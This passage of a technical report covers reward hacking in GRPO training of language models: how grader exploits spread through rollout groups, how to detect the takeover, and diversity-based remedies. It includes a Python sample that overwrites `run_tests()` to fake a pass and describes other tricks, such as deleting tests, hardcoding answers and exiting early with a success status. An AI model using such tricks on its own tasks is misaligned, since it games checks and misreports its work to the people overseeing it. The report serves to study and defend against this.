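# Diversity maintenance against exploits in group-relative reinforcement learning

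## Group-relative training, exploits and evolutionary terms

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, an automatic grader scores the answers, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the method, which has since become a default choice for tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A known weakness is that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score, because the update relies on differences between scores. This can happen because the prompt is easy, or because every answer now exploits the same flaw in the grader.

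Evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection, has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a population of candidate solutions becomes uniform too early. Several of its remedies can be applied to GRPO, but they have drawbacks and don't always have the desired effect.

### How a GRPO step works

The model in training is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. At each step the policy writes K complete answers, called rollouts, to one prompt, and these K rollouts form a group. Common values of K are 8 and 16; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The grader gives each rollout i a reward r_i, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then turns rewards into advantages:

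$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update changes the model's weights to raise the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the probability of any token.

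Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict what reward to expect, and GRPO saves that expense by using the group mean. As Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain, subtracting the mean is harmless as long as each rollout's reward depends on that rollout alone: it makes the update less noisy and leaves its expected direction unchanged. (Rewards for diversity break this condition, with consequences that need a section of their own.)

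The division by σ is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping it because it biases the optimization, and named the result Dr. GRPO. With pass-or-fail rewards, if k of the K rollouts pass, σ equals √(k(K−k))/K. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the whole update for a prompt is then the contrast between the average passing rollout and the average failing one, multiplied by σ with the division and by σ² without it.

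If two rollouts in a group of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Without dividing by σ, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. The advantages for other splits of a group of eight are as follows.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Update size, with division | Update size, without |
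|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |

### Proxy rewards, exploits and honest solutions

The score a grader gives is a proxy reward: it stands in for what the designer wants and may come apart from it. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The training environment defines its own function, `run_tests()`, which tries the answer on a dozen lists and raises an error at the first mismatch. The environment then loads the model's code and calls `run_tests()`. Now the model submits this:

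```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The new `run_tests()` replaces the environment's version. The call does nothing and raises no error, and the grader records a pass.

An exploit is a way to earn the proxy reward without doing the intended task. An honest solution attempts the intended task, and it may pass or fail. For example, a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry is honest, but it fails on any list whose largest number appears twice. The grader measures only whether a solution passes, not whether it is honest.

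In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built this kind of overwriting loophole into LeetCode problems and classified every rollout as correct, hacking or other. The "other" class includes honest attempts with bugs along with everything else that neither solved the problem nor cheated. Studies that classify rollouts this way can therefore measure how often a model cheats, but not how often it still attempts an honest solution.

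Exploits in larger software tasks are more varied. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines environments where the model must fix a reported issue in a real code repository and hidden tests decide the reward. Known exploits there include deleting or modifying tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. The paper focuses on a subtler exploit. If the environment's builders leave later version history in the repository, the model can look up the real fix and copy it. The resulting code is correct even though the model has not done the task, so inspecting the final program would not always reveal an exploit.

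GRPO gives every pass in a group the same advantage, whether it is honest or an exploit. Suppose a group has one honest pass, three exploits that pass and four honest failures. According to the table, each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Exploits therefore receive three quarters of the positive advantage, while all of the negative advantage goes to honest attempts.

### Why equal rewards stop the learning

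Repeat such updates and the exploit may come to fill the group. Let all K rollouts earn the same reward c. Then

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}(c + c + \dots + c) = c,$$
$$r_i - \bar r = c - c = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is a zero-variance group. Since σ is also zero, the version that divides by σ gives 0/0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a tiny constant to σ, which also makes the advantage zero. Clipping doesn't change this, because any multiple of a zero advantage is zero.

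One term can survive. Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here π_θ is the current policy and π_ref is a reference model, usually a copy from earlier in training. The divergence is zero when the two agree. *DeepSeekMath* put it directly in the training objective, with a weight of 0.04, rather than in the reward. It therefore does not cancel when the rewards are equal, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that it is the only term left in a zero-variance group.

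The penalty offers limited protection. If the reference dates from before the exploit spread, the penalty pulls the policy weakly back toward its old mixture of answers. But the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, so after the exploit had taken over, a reset would make the penalty pull the policy toward the exploit. Many researchers also leave the penalty out. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero and describes that as standard practice.

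Zero-variance groups are common even without cheating. If a single rollout passes with probability p, all K rollouts get the same result with probability p^K + (1−p)^K. For K = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance. He et al. found complete collapse in 28 to 45% of training batches, even though loss and accuracy curves looked stable throughout. They interpret a group of all passes as evidence that the problem is easy. With a flawed grader, it could equally be a hard problem on which every rollout cheats, and the rewards would be identical.

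When a group gives no learning signal, the policy's answers to that group's prompt can still shift, because other prompts in the batch change the shared weights.

### The evolutionary vocabulary

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, called a population. In the basic loop that Eiben and Schoenauer describe in *Evolutionary Computing*, the algorithm scores each candidate with a fitness function, picks parents with a preference for fitter ones (selection), makes new candidates by altering or recombining the parents (variation), and replaces old candidates with some of the new ones. Selection pushes the population toward higher quality but reduces its diversity, and variation adds diversity back.

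When selection removes diversity too soon, it causes premature convergence, which *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) defines as the population collapsing to identical or very similar candidates before it has explored the search space properly. Many of the countermeasures rely on niches. In ecology, a niche is a part of the environment that supports a particular form of life. *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (2018) uses the word for a region of the search space and calls the similar candidates in that region a species. For language models, this report uses only the term "niche", meaning a set of solutions treated as being of the same kind. For example, all rollouts that overwrite `run_tests()` could form one niche, and all rollouts that sort the list could form another.

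Evolutionary terms map fairly directly onto GRPO. The group corresponds to the population, the proxy reward to fitness, and the update to selection. Premature convergence corresponds to a policy whose rollouts all come from one niche. Researchers already draw this analogy. Gao and colleagues liken GRPO to selection in a finite population, and *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) splits its training signal into a majority vote for selection and a novelty score for variation.

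Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the comparison a mathematical form. Biologists model selection with the replicator equation,

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

in which the share p_i of type i grows when its fitness f_i exceeds the population average. Rad and colleagues group a model's answers into good and bad kinds and derive a close relative of this equation for GRPO. The direction of change depends on a single number J, the rate at which good answers pass minus the rate at which bad answers pass. If J is positive the bad kind dies out, and if J is negative it takes over. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

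Honest attempts can be treated as the good kind and an exploit as the bad kind. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time and the exploit always passes, J is −0.4 and training favors the exploit. The experiment supports this reading only indirectly, because its errors came from a noise setting and not from a trick the model had learned. Still, the calculation shows why the danger is greater on hard tasks, where honest attempts pass so rarely that even an unreliable exploit can pass more often.

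When the grader accepts several kinds of answer equally often, training tends to favor the most common kind. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that the training objective does not depend on how probability is spread among accepted answers, and that sampling then favors the answers that are already common. A common solution appears more often in the group, so it is reinforced more and becomes even more common. A solution with a probability far below 1/K, where K is the group size, usually isn't sampled. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

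Once an exploit is established, sampling an honest solution is not enough to reinforce it either. Suppose the other seven rollouts are exploits that pass. If the honest rollout also passes, all rewards are equal and its advantage is zero. If it fails, its advantage is the −2.65 in the table. The proxy reward alone can therefore make rare honest attempts less likely, but not more likely.

### Where the comparison fails

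An evolutionary population persists between generations, and in schemes where parents and offspring compete for survival, the best candidate found so far stays until a better one displaces it. GRPO does not guarantee this. It discards all K rollouts after using them and samples a new group from the updated policy the next time the prompt appears. If it samples an excellent honest solution at step 100, all that remains at step 101 is a slightly higher probability of sampling that solution again.

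GRPO more closely resembles an estimation-of-distribution algorithm. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) describes this class as evolving a probability model instead of a population. The algorithm samples candidates from the model, evaluates them, and uses the results to define the next model, which is close to what GRPO does. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) reports that very small samples carry a high risk of genetic drift, in which chance fluctuations rather than fitness determine what survives. Its numerical thresholds concern simple test problems and are of little use for language models, but Lochab and colleagues saw the same effect in a small artificial setting. They started several correct answers at equal probability, and GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

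The designer of an evolutionary algorithm sets its mutation rate, and mutation can bring back a lost type late in the search. GRPO's only built-in variation, by contrast, is the randomness of sampling from the policy, which shrinks as the policy concentrates. GRPO also uses the same weights for all prompts, which has no equivalent in an ordinary population, so a trick that earns reward on one prompt can spread to thousands of others. Deng and colleagues included this spread in their simulator of how cheating develops.

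These differences affect which remedies transfer easily to GRPO. Fitness sharing needs only the current group, because it divides a solution's reward by the number of similar solutions present. An archive of past solutions is harder to add, because GRPO doesn't keep solutions from one group to the next, so the archive has to store them.

They also leave open what a remedy preserves. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added a diversity score to the reward, partly so that groups with uniform correctness scores would still produce an update. In a group of eight exploits, the same change would restart learning but favor whichever exploit is most unusual. If one rollout overwrites the tests, another deletes them and a third exits early, the group is diverse even if no rollout attempts the task. Whether a technique preserves several kinds of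 solution and whether it preserves honest ones therefore have to be checked separately.

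## Detecting that an exploit is taking over

An exploit spreads through GRPO training in two stages. At first, most groups are mixed, with some rollouts passing and some failing, and the exploit spreads because it passes more often than honest attempts do. Later, most groups are saturated, meaning every rollout passes, nearly all of them through the exploit, so comparing rollouts within a group gives no signal. Counting zero-variance groups therefore detects the exploit only at saturation, when it is already close to universal. Detecting it earlier requires examining the rollouts themselves.

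### A worked example with 16 rollouts

Suppose each group has K = 16 rollouts, an exploit always passes, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If the exploit makes up a share s of the rollouts, a random rollout passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8s, and all 16 rollouts in a group pass with probability (0.2 + 0.8s)^16.

| Exploit share | Pass rate of all rollouts | Groups in which all 16 pass | Honest successes that earn zero advantage |
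|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 75% | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| 93% | 94% | 40% | 42% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% | 89% |

Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains one exploit that passes and 15 honest attempts, three of which solve the problem. Each of the four passing rollouts gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the 12 failures gets −0.58. The honest attempts therefore average −0.12, compared with +1.73 for the exploit.

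When the exploit produces half of the rollouts, average reward has already risen from 20%, the average for honest attempts, to 60%. Yet only about one group in 3,500 is all-pass, so nearly every group still yields an update. By the time 40% of groups yield no update, 93% of rollouts are exploits.

An honest success gets zero advantage when all the other rollouts pass too. This almost never happens at an exploit share of 50%, but it happens 89% of the time at 99%. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one rollout fails, and the honest success gets +0.26, the same as each exploit. The failed rollout is also an honest attempt and gets −3.87, so the little signal that remains still pushes the policy away from honest attempts.

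The example gives the exploit the same share on every prompt, but in real runs the share will vary between prompts. If a model always exploits half of its prompts and never the others, the average share is 50%, but half of all groups already give no learning signal. Batch averages can hide this, so it helps to record the figures for each prompt.

### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

An exploit beats honest attempts because it passes more often. Separately, the frequency effect described earlier favors whichever accepted solution is already common. Lochab and colleagues break this effect into four steps. They treat all answers that share a reasoning strategy as one solution y, which corresponds to a niche, and write π(y) for its probability.

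The process starts with a sampling imbalance. In a group of K rollouts, solution y appears Kπ(y) times on average, so common solutions supply more of the data. Chance alone can also create an imbalance. If two solutions are equally likely and no others occur, a group of 16 splits evenly only about 20% of the time.

The update then amplifies the imbalance. All accepted rollouts share the same advantage, A⁺, so the total push toward a solution is A⁺ times the number of copies of that solution in the group.

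Over many updates the gap between two accepted solutions widens. For a simple policy with one adjustable score per solution, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in the log-ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\,\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate. If the solutions have probabilities of 40% and 10%, the difference on the right is 0.30. When they reach 60% and 5%, the difference is 0.55, and the ratio grows almost twice as fast.

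Finally, the rarer solution drops out of the data once its probability falls far below 1/K, which is 6.25% for K = 16. It gets no push of its own, while the sampled solutions keep growing at its expense. Lochab and colleagues call this last step irreversible. They observed all four steps in an artificial task with three correct outputs, where they could read off every probability directly. (Their remedy, UCPO, belongs with the rewards for rare solutions.)

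The theorem covers correct answers, but "correct" means whatever the grader accepts, and the proof uses only the fact that all accepted answers get the same advantage. It therefore applies equally to a passing exploit, with two limits. The theorem assumes that A⁺ is positive, so the drift stops in an all-pass group, where A⁺ is zero. It also compares only solutions that always pass, whereas an honest strategy that passes 20% of the time also receives negative advantages for its failures. If honest attempts always passed, the frequency effect would protect them, because they start out far more common than the exploit.

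A real model differs from the simple policy because all its answers share weights. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze that case. They call any wrong answer that the grader accepts a hack, including honest but buggy code that slips past weak tests. Let p_H be the probability of a hack, p_G that of a correct answer, p their sum and q = p_H/p the hacked share of accepted answers. If the grader accepts every correct answer and training follows the exact gradient, then

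$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in weight space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. Hack bias is never negative and increases with the hacked share, much like the frequency effect described by Lochab and colleagues. Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if weight changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers.

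The factor p(1−p) reproduces the two stages. In the worked example it is 0.24 when the exploit share is 50% and 0.008 when the share is 99%. Training thus changes the mixture quickly while many rollouts still fail, and then almost leaves it where it is. (Dividing advantages by σ, as standard GRPO does, softens the slowdown but doesn't prevent it.)

### A takeover on LeetCode problems

One experiment shows the process in a model that had almost never cheated before. Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The environment had the `run_tests()` loophole described earlier. The prompt mentioned that a function of that name would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could define the function itself. Training ran for 200 steps of 256 rollouts each, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

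Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, the exploit took over within about 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems, the trained model passed only because of its own test function 79% of the time. Another 14% of the time, it wrote a correct solution but still overwrote the tests. The researchers varied the function's name at evaluation, so the model had not just memorized one string. Models trained without the loophole exploited it about 0% of the time.

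The exploit's starting rate was 0.09%, about 70 times lower than 1/K, so an attempt appeared roughly once every four steps. Lochab and colleagues' argument implies that a solution that rare should have had little chance, but their model leaves out two things that helped the exploit. First, on a hard problem it could be the only pass in its group, which gives it an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible with 16 rollouts. Second, the same trick worked on every other problem, so it could spread through the shared weights. An honest solution that has become rare after a takeover lacks the first benefit because the other rollouts in its group also pass, and it often lacks the second because each problem needs its own algorithm. A rare honest solution is therefore much less likely to spread than the exploit was when it was rare.

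In 14% of answers, the model wrote correct code but also overwrote the tests. Once the overwritten function reliably reports a pass, correct code earns no more reward than wrong code. Late in training, some runs produced fewer of these answers and more pure exploits, so the model was solving the problem less often.

A model's initial rate of cheating is a poor guide to when exploits will take over. Deng and colleagues ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode problems, across two loopholes, two sizes of Qwen3 and 33 training recipes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were exploits. Some models that cheated more before training reached onset later than models that had cheated less. Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others, the prediction was off by 23.5% on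 average.

More rollouts per prompt can make the onset earlier. This is consistent with the odds of sampling a rare exploit. If an exploit's probability is 0.09%, a group of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing it, compared with 1.4% for a group of 16. Larger groups are also more likely to contain rare honest solutions. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct answers compete only weakly with the exploit.

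Early frequency also does not show which exploit will take over. In the second loophole, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing only those was enough to earn full reward. Among the rollouts that passed this way, flawed general solutions were common at first and programs with hardcoded answers were much rarer. The hardcoded programs still came to dominate, presumably because they pass the visible tests more reliably.

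### An exploit that fades and returns

An exploit can also fade before it takes over. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gave two models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to `run_tests()` on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs.

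During roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the test function, but with assertions that their own solutions failed. These attempts earned little reward, and between about step 10 and step 25 the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, but solved few. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this exploit took over. At the end, Phi-4-mini exploited 99.9% of test problems and Llama 78.9%. With write access removed, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of LeetCode problems, whereas the same models trained without write access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

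Wu and Tang suspected that the exploit returned because the models earned too little reward from honest solutions. They first trained on easy and medium problems instead. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Easier problems differ in other ways too, so their second test changed only the reward. They capped how many correct rollouts, out of 256 per step, could contribute to the update, and lowered the cap from 50 to 10. In both models, the exploit returned sooner when the cap was lower.

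This is fairly direct evidence that the balance of reward decides the outcome, although it comes from small models and one kind of loophole. Wu and Tang also propose that the honest phase improved the later exploit by teaching the models what a passing answer looks like, but the cap experiment does not test that idea.

A falling rate of exploit attempts early in training may mean only that the current version of the exploit doesn't work yet. Logging only successful exploits would miss the first wave of attempts. Separate counts of attempts and successes would show many attempts with little success, then few attempts, then many that succeed.

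### Models that learn the exploit slowly or not at all

An exploit does not always take over. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, notes that a consistent flaw is exploitable only if the policy can reach whatever triggers it. It tabulates outcomes ranging from delayed learning to a plateau to complete collapse. In one experiment, in which a judge model scored answers to mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

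The results in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) contrast with the LeetCode results. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model sees one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. Training rewards the model when the test passes, while a separate check, not used in training, records whether the expression is right. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the real task despite the loophole.

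Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models that had resisted the exploit on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (1.2%) that turned out to be cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still cheated close to 0% of the time, but reinforcement learning now amplified the cheating in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at exploit rates of 80 to 90%, while two smaller models stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. In a further experiment on three small models, the exploit appeared sooner when cheats made up 10 or 20% of a fixed amount of fine-tuning data instead of 5%.

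Khalifa and colleagues closely examined how two models cheated, and each had converged on a single trick. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never touched the test file and instead changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. The frequency effect would produce this concentration, although the larger model may also have learned its trick from the fine-tuning examples.

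EleutherAI's undated report *Investigating reward hacking* describes an even slower case. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, and included hints from which a model could work out the flaw. It trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many configurations. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to use them very slowly, if at all. In the run shown in the report, the gap between the flawed grader's reward and a secure grader's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that gap were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

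This result contrasts with the LeetCode takeover, though both involve Qwen3 models. A likely reason is that one trick worked on every LeetCode problem, while EleutherAI divided its problems among 26 tricks, so each earned reward on only a fraction of the prompts and had less opportunity to build up. EleutherAI's related explanation is that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 of the exploit types, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the other types when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

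The model, its earlier training, the difficulty of the tasks and the reach of the exploit all affect whether a loophole makes a run collapse. A designer therefore can't assume that a given run will collapse because a loophole exists, or that the loophole is harmless because one run was clean.

### Counting silent groups

He and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much training signal a run is losing. The Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have practically no spread:

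$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\sigma_j < \tau\right]$$

N is the number of groups, σ_j is the standard deviation of rewards in group j, and the threshold τ, typically 10⁻⁶, allows for rounding errors. The measure needs almost no extra computation because GRPO already computes σ_j. Across 245 training configurations on mathematics problems, the average ACR over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The fitted line was accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR, so a run with an early ACR of 0.5 would end up about 15 percentage points below a run with an ACR of zero.

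That relationship depends on a sound grader. With a flawed one, a takeover can improve the ACR before making it worse. Suppose honest attempts pass 2% of the time. Before the exploit appears, 72% of groups of 16 fail completely, and the ACR is 0.72. When the exploit makes up 20% of attempts, almost every group contains both a pass and a failure, and the ACR drops to 0.02. He and colleagues interpret values near zero as optimal learning conditions, but here the policy would be efficiently learning the exploit. When the exploit makes up 99% of attempts, the ACR is back up to 0.85.

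Splitting the ACR into all-fail and all-pass groups removes part of the ambiguity. He and colleagues found that 24.8% of groups in one of their models failed completely and 15.2% passed completely. But the all-pass share still doesn't distinguish mastery from exploitation.

More elaborate statistics of the same kind cannot fix this. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, including prompts, answers, rewards, probabilities and gradients, has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, because the grader's verdicts drive everything in the record and are the same in both cases. The proof treats any labeling of the accepted answers as correct or hacked as possible. Someone who reads a program and sees that it replaces the tests with an empty function can rule out most of those labelings, but only by using knowledge of the task that the rewards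 do not contain. A useful alarm needs such knowledge too.

### Tracking the share of each strategy

One way to detect an exploit is to run a second, stricter grader that has no influence on training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models for 500 GRPO steps on difficult programming problems. The models had first been given synthetic documents about three ways to fool a common Python testing tool: exiting early with a success code, returning an object that claims to equal everything, and adding a configuration file that changes failures into passes. All three could fool the training grader. The strict grader blocked them by calling the function in a separate process and comparing the outputs as text.

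In all four models, the pass rate on the training grader rose above the rate on the strict one, and the known tricks accounted for most of the gap. Hu and colleagues counted a rollout as a confirmed exploit only if its code contained a known trick, passed the training grader, and failed the strict grader. Requiring all three guards against misreading the gap, because a program may contain a trick that never runs, and a strict grader may reject a program for unrelated reasons.

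Their strict grader was also flawed, and the Qwen models passed it mainly by hardcoding answers to the tests, a trick that was not on the list. So a pass rate on a stricter grader is an upper limit on honest success only if the remaining flaws are small. The pass rate also does not measure how often the model still attempts the task and fails. Measuring that requires labeling each rollout's strategy.

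*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence to date the onset of an exploit in training where written criteria guide the score. The onset is the first step where the gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward is large and the shortcut is also common among high-scoring answers. The procedure tries 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most frequent result, so the date doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. Requiring both signals makes sense for code as well. The gap alone would have misled EleutherAI, because its weak tests accepted honest bugs. In Wu and Tang's first steps, the rewritten tests didn't work, so counting them would have been misleading without the gap.

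The choice of threshold determines how much warning an alarm gives. In the LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B, a run counted as taken over once exploits outnumbered correct answers, while Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half of all rollouts. In the worked example, exploits outnumber correct answers once they reach about 17% of rollouts. Both thresholds are reached well before saturation, while honest successes still earn an advantage, and the ACR would not register the exploit at either point.

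For each prompt, a useful log records the share of honest attempts, the share of honest successes, and the attempts and successes of every known exploit. It should also include a category for passing answers that fit none of these labels, since a list of known exploits will miss new ones. Deciding which answers to group together is a separate problem.

### Repairs that treat every pass as a success

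Some methods try to recover a training signal from groups whose responses all receive the same reward. These methods work well when the grader is sound, but a group whose responses all pass by exploiting the grader needs the opposite treatment.

AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization), which He and colleagues propose along with the ACR, adds invented rewards to the calculation of the mean and standard deviation. No rollouts stand behind these rewards. When the ACR exceeds a threshold, an all-pass group receives V virtual rewards:

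$$v_k = 1 - \frac{k}{V+1}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, V$$

The virtual rewards all lie below 1, so they pull the mean below the real rewards. With eight rollouts that all score 1 and an ACR of 0.64, the method adds seven virtual rewards, from 0.875 down to 0.125. The mean falls to 0.77, the standard deviation becomes 0.30, and each real rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 instead of zero.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-ZVP, which gives each token in an all-pass group the advantage αH. Here α is a constant and H is the entropy of the policy's choice at that token, so the tokens where the policy was most uncertain get the largest boost. The stated aim is to reinforce certainty and encourage the model to exploit paths that work.

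In mathematics, AVSPO raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO, and RL-ZVP gained up to 8.61 points on a single benchmark. But both papers used training problems with known answers, where an all-pass group nearly always means the model has solved the problem. Neither tested a grader with an exploitable flaw.

With such a grader, the formulas suggest that both methods would strengthen the exploit, though no experiment supports this inference. In the worked example at an exploit share of 99%, honest attempts make up 1% of all rollouts. They make up only 0.2% of rollouts in all-pass groups, because four out of five honest attempts fail and a single failure means the group is not all-pass. A method that raises the probability of the responses in all-pass groups therefore shifts the policy further toward the exploit, whereas ordinary GRPO would leave the policy unchanged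 on those groups.

After finishing its solution, the model may either stop or begin to redefine the tests. Entropy at that token is high as long as both options are likely, so RL-ZVP's update would be largest there on prompts where all rollouts pass, some honestly and some through the exploit. Since the update reinforces both choices, the more common one would tend to gain.

AVSPO can run without its risky half, the repair for all-pass groups. He and colleagues tested the repairs for all-pass and all-fail groups separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Accuracy was 58.6% with plain GRPO, 60.8% with the all-pass repair alone, 63.2% with the all-fail repair alone, and 67.2% with both. The all-fail repair alone thus kept more than half of the gain. Under a flawed grader, however, it can also favor the exploit. If the exploit always passes, an all-fail group contains only honest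 attempts, and the repair gives each of them a negative advantage. This effect should be small while the exploit is rare.

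## Defining what counts as a different solution

A training program needs a measure of which rollouts are alike to protect rare solutions. In mathematical reasoning, a useful measure separates factoring from the quadratic formula. A measure meant to counter exploits must also place exploits and honest attempts in different niches, and few researchers have designed one for that purpose. The table compares five options, using an overwritten `run_tests()` as the example exploit.

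| Measure | What it registers | What it can miss | Cost of one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How uncertain the policy is at each token | Whether two answers take the same approach | Almost nothing, because the policy already computes the probabilities |
| Embedding distance | Similarity in topic and wording | Two added lines that disable the tests | One pass of a small model per answer |
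| Program structure | Functions, loops and calls in the code | What the code does when it runs | Parsing, with no model |
| Judge clusters | The overall approach | Details that the prompt says to ignore | One or more queries to a large model per group |
| Execution behavior | Changes to the grader's functions and files | Exploits that leave these alone | A few checks during a run that happens anyway |

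### Wording and meaning

Token entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over an answer. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to show why entropy is a poor guide to strategy. Two rollouts can both apply the quadratic formula, with one writing out √(25 − 24) and the other going straight to (5 ± 1)/2. Their tokens differ but their strategy is the same, whereas factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different strategy. Similarly, a policy that always overwrites the tests can still have high entropy if it varies its comments and variable names. Entropy also describes the policy rather than any pair of rollouts, so it can't be used to assign a rollout to a niche.

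Other measures compare the finished answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use two of them in a method called DIVER. Textual diversity is 1 − BLEU, averaged over the other rollouts in the group, where BLEU is a score for how many word sequences two texts share. Equational diversity is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other rollout. An answer with five formulas, two of them found nowhere else, scores 0.4. Equational diversity comes closer to comparing strategies, but it only works for answers that contain formulas.

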